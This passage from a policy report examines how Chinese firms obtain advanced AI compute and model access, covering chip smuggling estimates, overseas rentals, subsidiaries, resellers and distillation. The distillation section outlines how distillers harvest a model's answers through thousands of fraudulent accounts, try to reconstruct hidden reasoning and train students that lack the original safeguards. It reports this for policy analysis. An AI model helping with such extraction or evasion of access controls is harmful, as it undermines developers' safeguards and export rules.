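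Cen and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and advise users to check important edges against the original source. The map is good evidence that a reported relationship existed, and a quick way to trace a company's known suppliers and customers. However, a route's absence from the map is poor evidence that it does not exist, and a single unknown route may be enough to provide access to compute or models.

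### Who owns the computing power

Estimates of chip ownership provide some of the missing data on volume. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) converts different chips into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly 25% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

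The five largest US operators of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares imply that ownership is at least as concentrated as it would be among about nine equal owners. The map's compute slice is as concentrated as it would be with 18.4 equal-sized companies. The two numbers measure different things, but the difference is consistent with the warning by Cen and colleagues that concentration would probably look higher if they could weight companies by revenue.

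The ownership figures are estimates too. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half between them using analysts' estimates and capital spending. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any one company's share.

Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million units come from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself rather than buying from Nvidia. These TPUs make up about a fifth of the world total. A licence requirement on Nvidia's sales would not cover them, though one on TSMC's production probably would.

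Ownership figures do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. It estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, but also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Meta is one of the four largest owners but had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its data, so it could be a major user of compute without supplying much of it to others. Ownership figures help an analyst see how much a company could supply, but the analyst also needs a map of relationships to see whom it supplies.

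Governments outside the United States and China are adding new owners of AI projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, excludes US and Chinese projects and had counted 184 government-backed AI projects by June 2026. About 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres.

Like the map, the index looks different depending on whether one counts projects or money. CNAS (2026) reports that India has the most projects, with 11. But the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for almost two-thirds of disclosed spending, some of which is only planned.

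The index can also be used to check Nvidia's position without relying on the 36 seeds. CNAS finds Nvidia's GPUs in 45% of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. Governments often build these data centres to reduce their dependence on American clouds, but most still need American chips. If the trend continues, rules on renting compute will have to cover more owners in more countries, while rules on selling chips will still apply to the same few suppliers.

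## Compute: diverted chips, rented servers and shared clusters

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but this excludes smuggled chips and rented servers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that servers rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If those estimates are right, Epoch AI's figure omits more than two-fifths of the compute available to Chinese developers.

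### Diversion through resellers

Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country without export authorisation. It usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. A company outside China orders servers, apparently for its own data centre, and hands them to brokers who send them to China. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so part of the trade there is visible. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, though one vendor described a single order for 2,000.

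In the largest criminal case, the Justice Department has charged several employees of the US server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Prosecutors say that the front company could not have stored or used so much equipment and that most of it went to China. They specify an amount reaching China only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers arrived there. Most allegations of this kind were still unproven in court when Epoch AI published its estimates in April 2026. An exception is the far smaller Hao Global case, where a plea deal covers 1,776 H100 chips.

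Epoch AI added up the known cases from 2024 and 2025 and got the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for 111,000, so two disputed cases make up almost 90% of the total.

Epoch AI adjusts this count in two ways to produce its estimate. It discounts each case according to the evidence, because some of the alleged chips may never have reached China. For instance, it assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived. It also assumes that reporters and prosecutors have noticed only part of the trade, most likely about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of 25%, the median corresponds to roughly 130,000 detected H100-equivalents that arrived, less than half the number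 alleged. The detection rate is mostly a guess, based partly on the rates Epoch AI cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

A second method starts from the Chinese market and multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor

For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Multiplying the two lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give roughly 120,000. With an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors and a similar calculation for 2025, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

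Epoch AI averages the two results, giving more weight to the first, and gets a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. The combined range is narrower than either method's own range, which would be reasonable if their errors were independent. But some cases appear in both, and resale evidence collected by the Financial Times may cover some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

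Other researchers have reached similar results. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The table converts all three estimates to H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
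| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | n/a | n/a |
| Zakaria | n/a | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's market method also follows CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain a gap like this, though two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. The $3.2 billion gap, which covers only trade through Malaysia, would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

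By Epoch AI's figures, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. US policy may have contributed. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July.

### Renting across the border

Chinese companies have less reason to smuggle advanced chips if they can rent them in Malaysia. National Law Review traces the rental business to an ambiguity in a US rule of October 2023. The rule barred exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted such rentals. Demand for chips fell in China and rose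 in nearby countries, where data centres could serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of advanced US chips. Some of those chips were probably on their way to China, but import figures don't distinguish them from the chips that stayed.

In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) reports that US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power under contracts of five to seven years. Tan thinks these customers could also have rented inside the United States, but probably preferred other countries because American officials can gather intelligence more easily at home.

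Renting a chip can involve three companies. A landlord provides the building, power and cooling, a cloud company installs its servers there, and a tenant pays for time on them. The cloud company buys the chips, so the tenant may not appear in the sale, and the landlord may never deal with the tenant.

Leasing from foreign-owned data centres is a central way for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot, which names Alibaba and ByteDance among those training models offshore. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model with a little over twice the computing power of an H100.

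Tan suggests that INF Tech's chips would be enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is true of the largest models, but DeepSeek reported using a cluster of similar size to train V3, the model on which it built R1. That cluster had 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which are considerably weaker than Blackwell chips.

The largest rented sites are close together. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examined the overseas data centres tracked by Epoch AI that appear to have Chinese tenants. About 94% of these data centres' computing power is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the remaining computing power is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October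 2026.

ChinaTalk has to infer who most of the tenants are. DayOne, for example, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. The 94% figure also covers only sites Epoch AI can track, and a few hundred servers in an ordinary data centre would be much harder to notice than a campus in Johor.

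Chinese companies have also tried to own chips abroad. According to documents that the US House of Representatives released in November 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have added roughly as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

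### How much do Chinese companies rent?

IFP's forecast adds up compute from Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the totals in H100-equivalents.

| | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All sources | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Remote share | 22% | 32% |

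These shares are the source of the widely reported claim that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Business Standard repeats the claim from Nikkei Asia.

IFP also expects about 65% of the 2027 total to come from US-designed chips. If almost all the rented chips are American designs, the total consists of 2.8 million rented chips, about 2.9 million US-designed chips inside China and about 3.1 million Chinese chips. The remote share therefore depends heavily on how many chips Chinese factories produce. If they delivered half as many as IFP expects and the number of rented chips stayed the same, remote access would make up 39% of the total.

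ChinaTalk's own model puts remote access at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third. The new model estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than IFP's figure. If that is a fifth of China's compute, the total is around 6 million, well above IFP's 4.6 million, so the two estimates differ mainly in the total.

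Both figures are rough. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the US rule of November 2026, says the amount of compute that Chinese companies can reach remotely is unknown. It notes that licences to buy H200s are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, but that there was no cap on how much a customer could rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

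Growth is just as uncertain. IFP expects remote access to nearly triple in about a year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected overseas leasing by large Chinese cloud companies to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so computing power should grow faster than electricity use, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference between the two forecasts. Neither forecast accounted for the US rule of November 2026 or Oracle's decision that month to cancel a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

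Rented chips make up a fifth of the total but a third of what ChinaTalk counts as usable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, and rented chips are more often in large clusters than Chinese-made ones are.

Developers also differ in how much they depend on rented compute. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rely more than others on overseas data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year.

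### Two disputed cases

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that some of the other 50,000 may have gone to China. They could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not check, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

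When these suspicions became public in 2025, Megaspeed said it complied with export rules, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion during its visits. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation. ChinaTalk now puts Megaspeed's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more. Critics have faulted the Commerce Department for not adding the company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The investigation does not establish that Megaspeed is guilty, and even if all the chips are found in Malaysia, investigators would need to establish who was using them.

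In the other case, the White House has accused Moonshot of using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy called accusations that Moonshot used restricted chips and distillation "entirely unfounded". Moonshot has attributed the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture, but that does not address which chips it used.

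Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a post on X that he had found signs that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. This evidence is indirect, and even if he is right, his method cannot show whether a company smuggled the chips or rented them. The statement about Moonshot's release schedule makes renting plausible. It is also disputed whether renting in Thailand would be illegal. BIS maintains that such arrangements were never lawful, but many companies had understood that they were.

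### Sharing compute

Developers also get computing power from rivals. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, although its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Such a deal gives the developer another supplier, but that supplier might benefit if the developer failed.

GPU marketplaces serve much smaller customers. A marketplace such as Vast.ai acts mainly as an intermediary between many chip owners and people who want to rent by the hour. A few rented GPUs are enough to run or fine-tune many open-weight models, so marketplaces matter most for small groups that already have a model.

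Could a developer put together enough small rentals to train a frontier model? The main obstacle is communication. In the simplest form of distributed training, each site has a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every step the sites combine their gradients, the lists of corrections that tell the model how to change. A model with 72 billion parameters produces 72 billion corrections. At two bytes each, that is 144 gigabytes:

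- Over a 400-gigabit link, common in AI data centres, sending them takes about 3 seconds.
- Over a 1-gigabit internet connection, it takes about 19 minutes.

A training step often takes only seconds, so chips connected over the ordinary internet would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's results. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces this waiting by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. Later methods also compress the data the sites send.

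These methods have made real training runs possible. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers in many places to give a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, further training by reinforcement learning. In 2026 a group using the Templar network trained Covenant-72B from scratch over the internet, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

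6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly a thousand times as much. The largest frontier runs since then have probably been bigger.

Memory is another limit. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model takes up more than a terabyte, which an eight-chip B200 server can hold. A trillion-parameter model would need more than eighty B200s at every site. One copy could instead be split between distant sites, but they would have to exchange data many times within each training step, which is still impractical over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers with one gaming chip each are therefore unlikely to train a frontier model soon, but an organisation that rents several medium-sized clusters has a better chance.

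Large companies can avoid much of the difficulty by laying fast private links between data centres. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest one across several data centres. If renters could do the same, ChinaTalk's 2,000-chip cut-off would exclude some useful clusters. Tan adds that companies could spread training over several clusters to hide its total size.

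### Which suppliers are chokepoints?

Nvidia is the hardest supplier to replace for a Chinese developer that wants to train frontier models. Its lead over Huawei is larger than shipments in China suggest, because chip counts don't reflect the large differences in performance and total production. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, which it considered very optimistic, and still put their combined computing power at only about 4% of Nvidia's worldwide output. Epoch AI's estimate is slightly lower, and it sees a shortage of high-bandwidth memory as the main constraint on Chinese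 production.

Replacing Nvidia would therefore take years. But Nvidia may not know where its chips end up. One smuggling broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. Nvidia may not inspect smaller orders, and when it does inspect servers, it cannot be sure they will stay where they are.

Server makers are more useful as a source of information than as a chokepoint, because they know who ordered each machine and where they sent it. The Supermicro allegations account for half of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, but the Financial Times also found Dell and Asus servers on the Chinese market, so a smuggler who lost one brand could probably switch to another within weeks. Closing Supermicro would also hurt its lawful customers.

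When chips are scarce, neoclouds and other rental providers are hard to replace, and a large tenant in Johor could wait many months for an equivalent cluster. Smaller developers would have the most trouble. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have less to fall back on. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research says middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

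This makes the Johor operators strong candidates if the government acts on all of them together, but weaker ones if it acts on only one. They are outside the United States but depend on US chips, so Washington and Nvidia both have some power over them. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If ByteDance is DayOne's largest customer, DayOne would fail that test by revenue. Forcing such operators to drop Chinese tenants would harm other customers less than closing the operators would, though the owners would lose much of their income and host governments would probably object.

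Closing a GPU marketplace would mainly hurt students, researchers and small businesses. Frontier developers need thousands of closely connected chips, which a marketplace cannot easily supply, and a small group that needs eight GPUs for a weekend can easily find them elsewhere, so the marketplace is not a chokepoint for either.

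## Model access: cloud resale, subsidiaries, brokers and distillation

When several companies stand between a model's developer and its user, the developer may not know whom it is serving. This can make access to a hosted model harder to control than it looks, even though the supplier, unlike a seller of chips, can cut off access at any time.

### Who knows the customer

The most direct route to a model is the developer's own API. The customer opens an account, gives a name and a payment method, and sends requests to the developer. The developer knows who the customer claims to be, and it handles every request and answer.

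Cloud companies also offer models, so a business renting servers from Amazon or Microsoft can add a model to the same bill. The cloud company then holds the customer's account and may run the model on its own machines. Its contract with the developer determines whether the developer learns the customer's name or can look at the requests.

The maker of an application, such as the bookkeeping program described earlier, sends its users' requests through its own account. The model's developer sees one large customer, although thousands of people may be using the application. Routing services such as OpenRouter add another layer by giving customers a single account for models from many developers and forwarding each request to a company that runs the chosen model.

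Unofficial resellers sell access without the developer's permission, often through accounts opened under false names. To the developer, these look like ordinary customers.

| Route | Who holds the user's account | Who handles the content |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace | Cloud company | Cloud company, and sometimes the developer |
| Application | Application's maker | The maker and whoever runs the model |
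| Routing service | Routing service | The service and whoever runs the model |
| Unofficial reseller | Reseller | The reseller and whoever runs the model |

A company that handles content does not necessarily read it. It may delete requests at once, keep them for a few weeks to check for abuse, or promise its customers never to look at them.

These routes can also be combined. An application might buy access from a routing service that buys it from a cloud company, and each may know only its immediate customer. The company running the model can still refuse a request for help with a nerve agent without knowing who sent it. Identity matters more when each request is harmless and the concern is who is asking, or how many such requests one organisation is making.

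### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list. Baidu declined to comment on the sales, and Alibaba and Tencent did not answer the newspaper's questions.

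The sales were lawful. The 1260H list does not by itself bar American companies from selling to the firms on it. Export controls mostly apply to named organisations and places, and a subsidiary registered in Singapore formally counts as a Singaporean business. The Next Web reports that the rules then in force blocked direct access to a handful of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but did not stop Chinese-owned companies from using other advanced models.

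A Singapore subsidiary may be a real local business. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes Singapore as a place where both sides want a presence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there, and Tencent has increased its investment. But a subsidiary may also be little more than a name on a contract, and even a subsidiary with a large local staff could let engineers in China use its account. Google conceded that geographical limits do little to stop a determined user.

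### Rules based on ownership

Developers can be stricter than the law, and Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI or Google. In September 2025 it extended its ban on customers in China to organisations elsewhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it does not sell. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere if it can apply its safeguards there and monitor for abuse. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told the Financial Times that a customer's nationality should not be the only test. Google offers its AI tools in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, under policies that forbid distillation.

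An ownership rule is harder to apply than a geographical one. A developer can estimate a customer's location from its network address, but it needs company records to find out who owns the customer, and those records can be ambiguous. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Each stake is a majority, but the Chinese company's indirect share of the Singapore firm is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The developer has to decide whether to go by the majority stake at each step or by the 36% share.

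Alibaba's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison of the two developers' policies. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba, whom it suspected of distillation, and reported them to the US government. It disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Anthropic refuses to serve Alibaba, but says operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts that spring.

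If both developers are right, neither policy kept distillers out. A developer that openly serves a Chinese-owned company gives it access, but has a named customer it can question and suspend. A ban ends that open access, but companies can still use the model covertly. The two cases do not show which policy gives away less, because that depends on what the users learned before each developer noticed them.

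Governments can also restrict access, with wider side effects. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable on 12 June 2026. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China and other countries might deploy them. Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide, so a restriction meant for a few users cut off everyone, at least for a time. By 7 July, a member of Singapore's parliament had asked how the country could secure its access to frontier AI, according to a reply from its digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

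### OpenAI and Cursor

A customer can also change owners while a contract is running. Cursor is a programming editor whose users can choose between AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and would provide no new ones in the meantime. It proposed 12 November as the final date.

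OpenAI could do this because its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Musk's ownership, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. His testimony was about distillation, and *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that he acknowledged xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent.

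So OpenAI had reason to worry about a competitor handling its models' answers in bulk. It also had a commercial motive, because its programming tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC (2026), a market research firm, concluded that the decision turned model access into a means of competing and strengthened Codex. Either motive could explain the decision, so it is unclear from the decision alone which mattered more.

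The cut-off would have been incomplete. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, the codes that link a request to an account. OpenAI would have known more about these users because they would have been its direct customers, but the models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled.

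OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November instead of cutting it off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but it has not said what those protections are.

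Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out that OpenAI has also not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats what TechCrunch labelled as guesses. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centre space to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic.

The change-of-control clause seems to have given OpenAI some bargaining power, if the new protections are as strong as OpenAI says. The case doesn't show how Cursor's users would have coped without the models, but it suggests that a developer may hesitate to cut off an intermediary that brings it many customers. This is a problem for any policy that relies on developers to cut off intermediaries voluntarily.

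### Unofficial resellers

When a developer refuses customers, they can switch to another model or look for an unofficial seller. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would block API access from China, Alibaba and Zhipu AI offered to help OpenAI's customers move to their models, according to DIGITIMES. But many people in China still wanted American models, and a market grew to supply them.

TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* summarises research on this market that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab published in May 2026. Services known as "transfer stations" advertise Anthropic's Claude models on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram, sometimes for a tenth of the official price. They can charge so little because they use free trial credits from accounts registered in bulk, split one subscription between dozens of users, or pay with stolen card details. Such low prices suggest that account bans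 had not yet made access scarce.

A reseller could also cut its costs by supplying a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Buyers can test for this by sending the same prompts many times to the reseller and to the official service, then checking whether the two sets of answers follow the same statistical pattern. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because the reseller can instruct any model to call itself Claude.

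*Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) applied a test of this kind to 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the published weights. These were ordinary hosting services, and the differences may have come from technical shortcuts rather than fraud. An auditor of Claude resellers doesn't have the model's weights and has to use Anthropic's own service for comparison. A reseller that supplies the real model only some of the time is also harder to catch.

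When a reseller substitutes a weaker model, its customers don't gain the frontier capability they paid for, so sales figures would overstate how far that capability has spread. Anyone who trains a model on the substitute's answers also gets worse training data. A reseller that does supply the real model could save every question and answer that passes through its servers and sell them as training data.

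Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic says such networks have no single point of failure, which is true of the accounts. A network's operator is a more promising target, since stopping it would disable thousands of accounts together. But the operator may be hard to identify or beyond the reach of US law, and so many sellers advertise openly that its customers could probably find a new seller within days.

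### How distillation works

Distillation usually starts from a student model that already has general abilities:

1. The distiller chooses an ability, such as fixing faulty code, and prepares a large set of prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards the poor answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.
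5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is weak.

In the original form of the technique, the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to everything else. Training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

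L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible words. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Perth.

A customer who receives only text sees a single word, w*. The student then learns from that word alone:

L = −log q(w*)

The distiller could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but it would need more than 700 answers to measure the 8% for Sydney with a standard error of one percentage point. A developer that returns only text therefore reveals much less with each answer.

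Developers often hide a model's reasoning as well. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full hidden reasoning or lists of probabilities, but they seem to have looked for substitutes. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning the model used, but it can still be useful for training.

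The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a student trained this way may in principle become better than its teacher.

DeepSeek's technical report on R1 (2025) shows how much a small model can gain from distillation. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and the model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation solved 47.0%. This was an easy case, since DeepSeek owned R1 and the Qwen model was much smaller. A large model already close to the frontier may gain far less.

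Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights or code, and the student learns little about abilities that the prompts never call on. The distiller also still needs chips, data and engineers for the initial training, which uses far more text. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

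Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and if a laboratory then publishes the weights, anyone can use the distilled model. The warning is plausible, because a distiller who collects only useful answers has no examples of the original model refusing. However, the distilled model's developer can add new safeguards.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

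In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation of Claude. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of distilling Claude too. The targets in the table include "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through many steps with little supervision.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
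| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

The first three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them, by Anthropic's count, and MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the exchanges. Alibaba's campaign was larger than the other three combined. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports what it targeted.

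The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Freifeld. If all 25,000 accounts were active for all 45 days, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer could reach in a morning. Limiting each account's use would therefore have stopped very little, so Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of accounts were working together.

Distillers also have to return whenever the teacher model improves, which gives its developer another chance to stop them. But a rival can begin learning from a new release quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

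Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in its February post with high confidence. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But the post only outlines the evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these laboratories and used the post to argue for export controls on chips.

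Other developers have made similar claims. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. The claims are hard to dismiss because three rivals report the same practice, even though all three would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors.

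The accused companies have said little in reply. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. China has called the American accusations slander, according to Up to Speed's *US boos distillation-style AI IP theft, China denies allegations*. The Chinese embassy said the claims about Moonshot, which concerned both distillation and chips, were unfounded.

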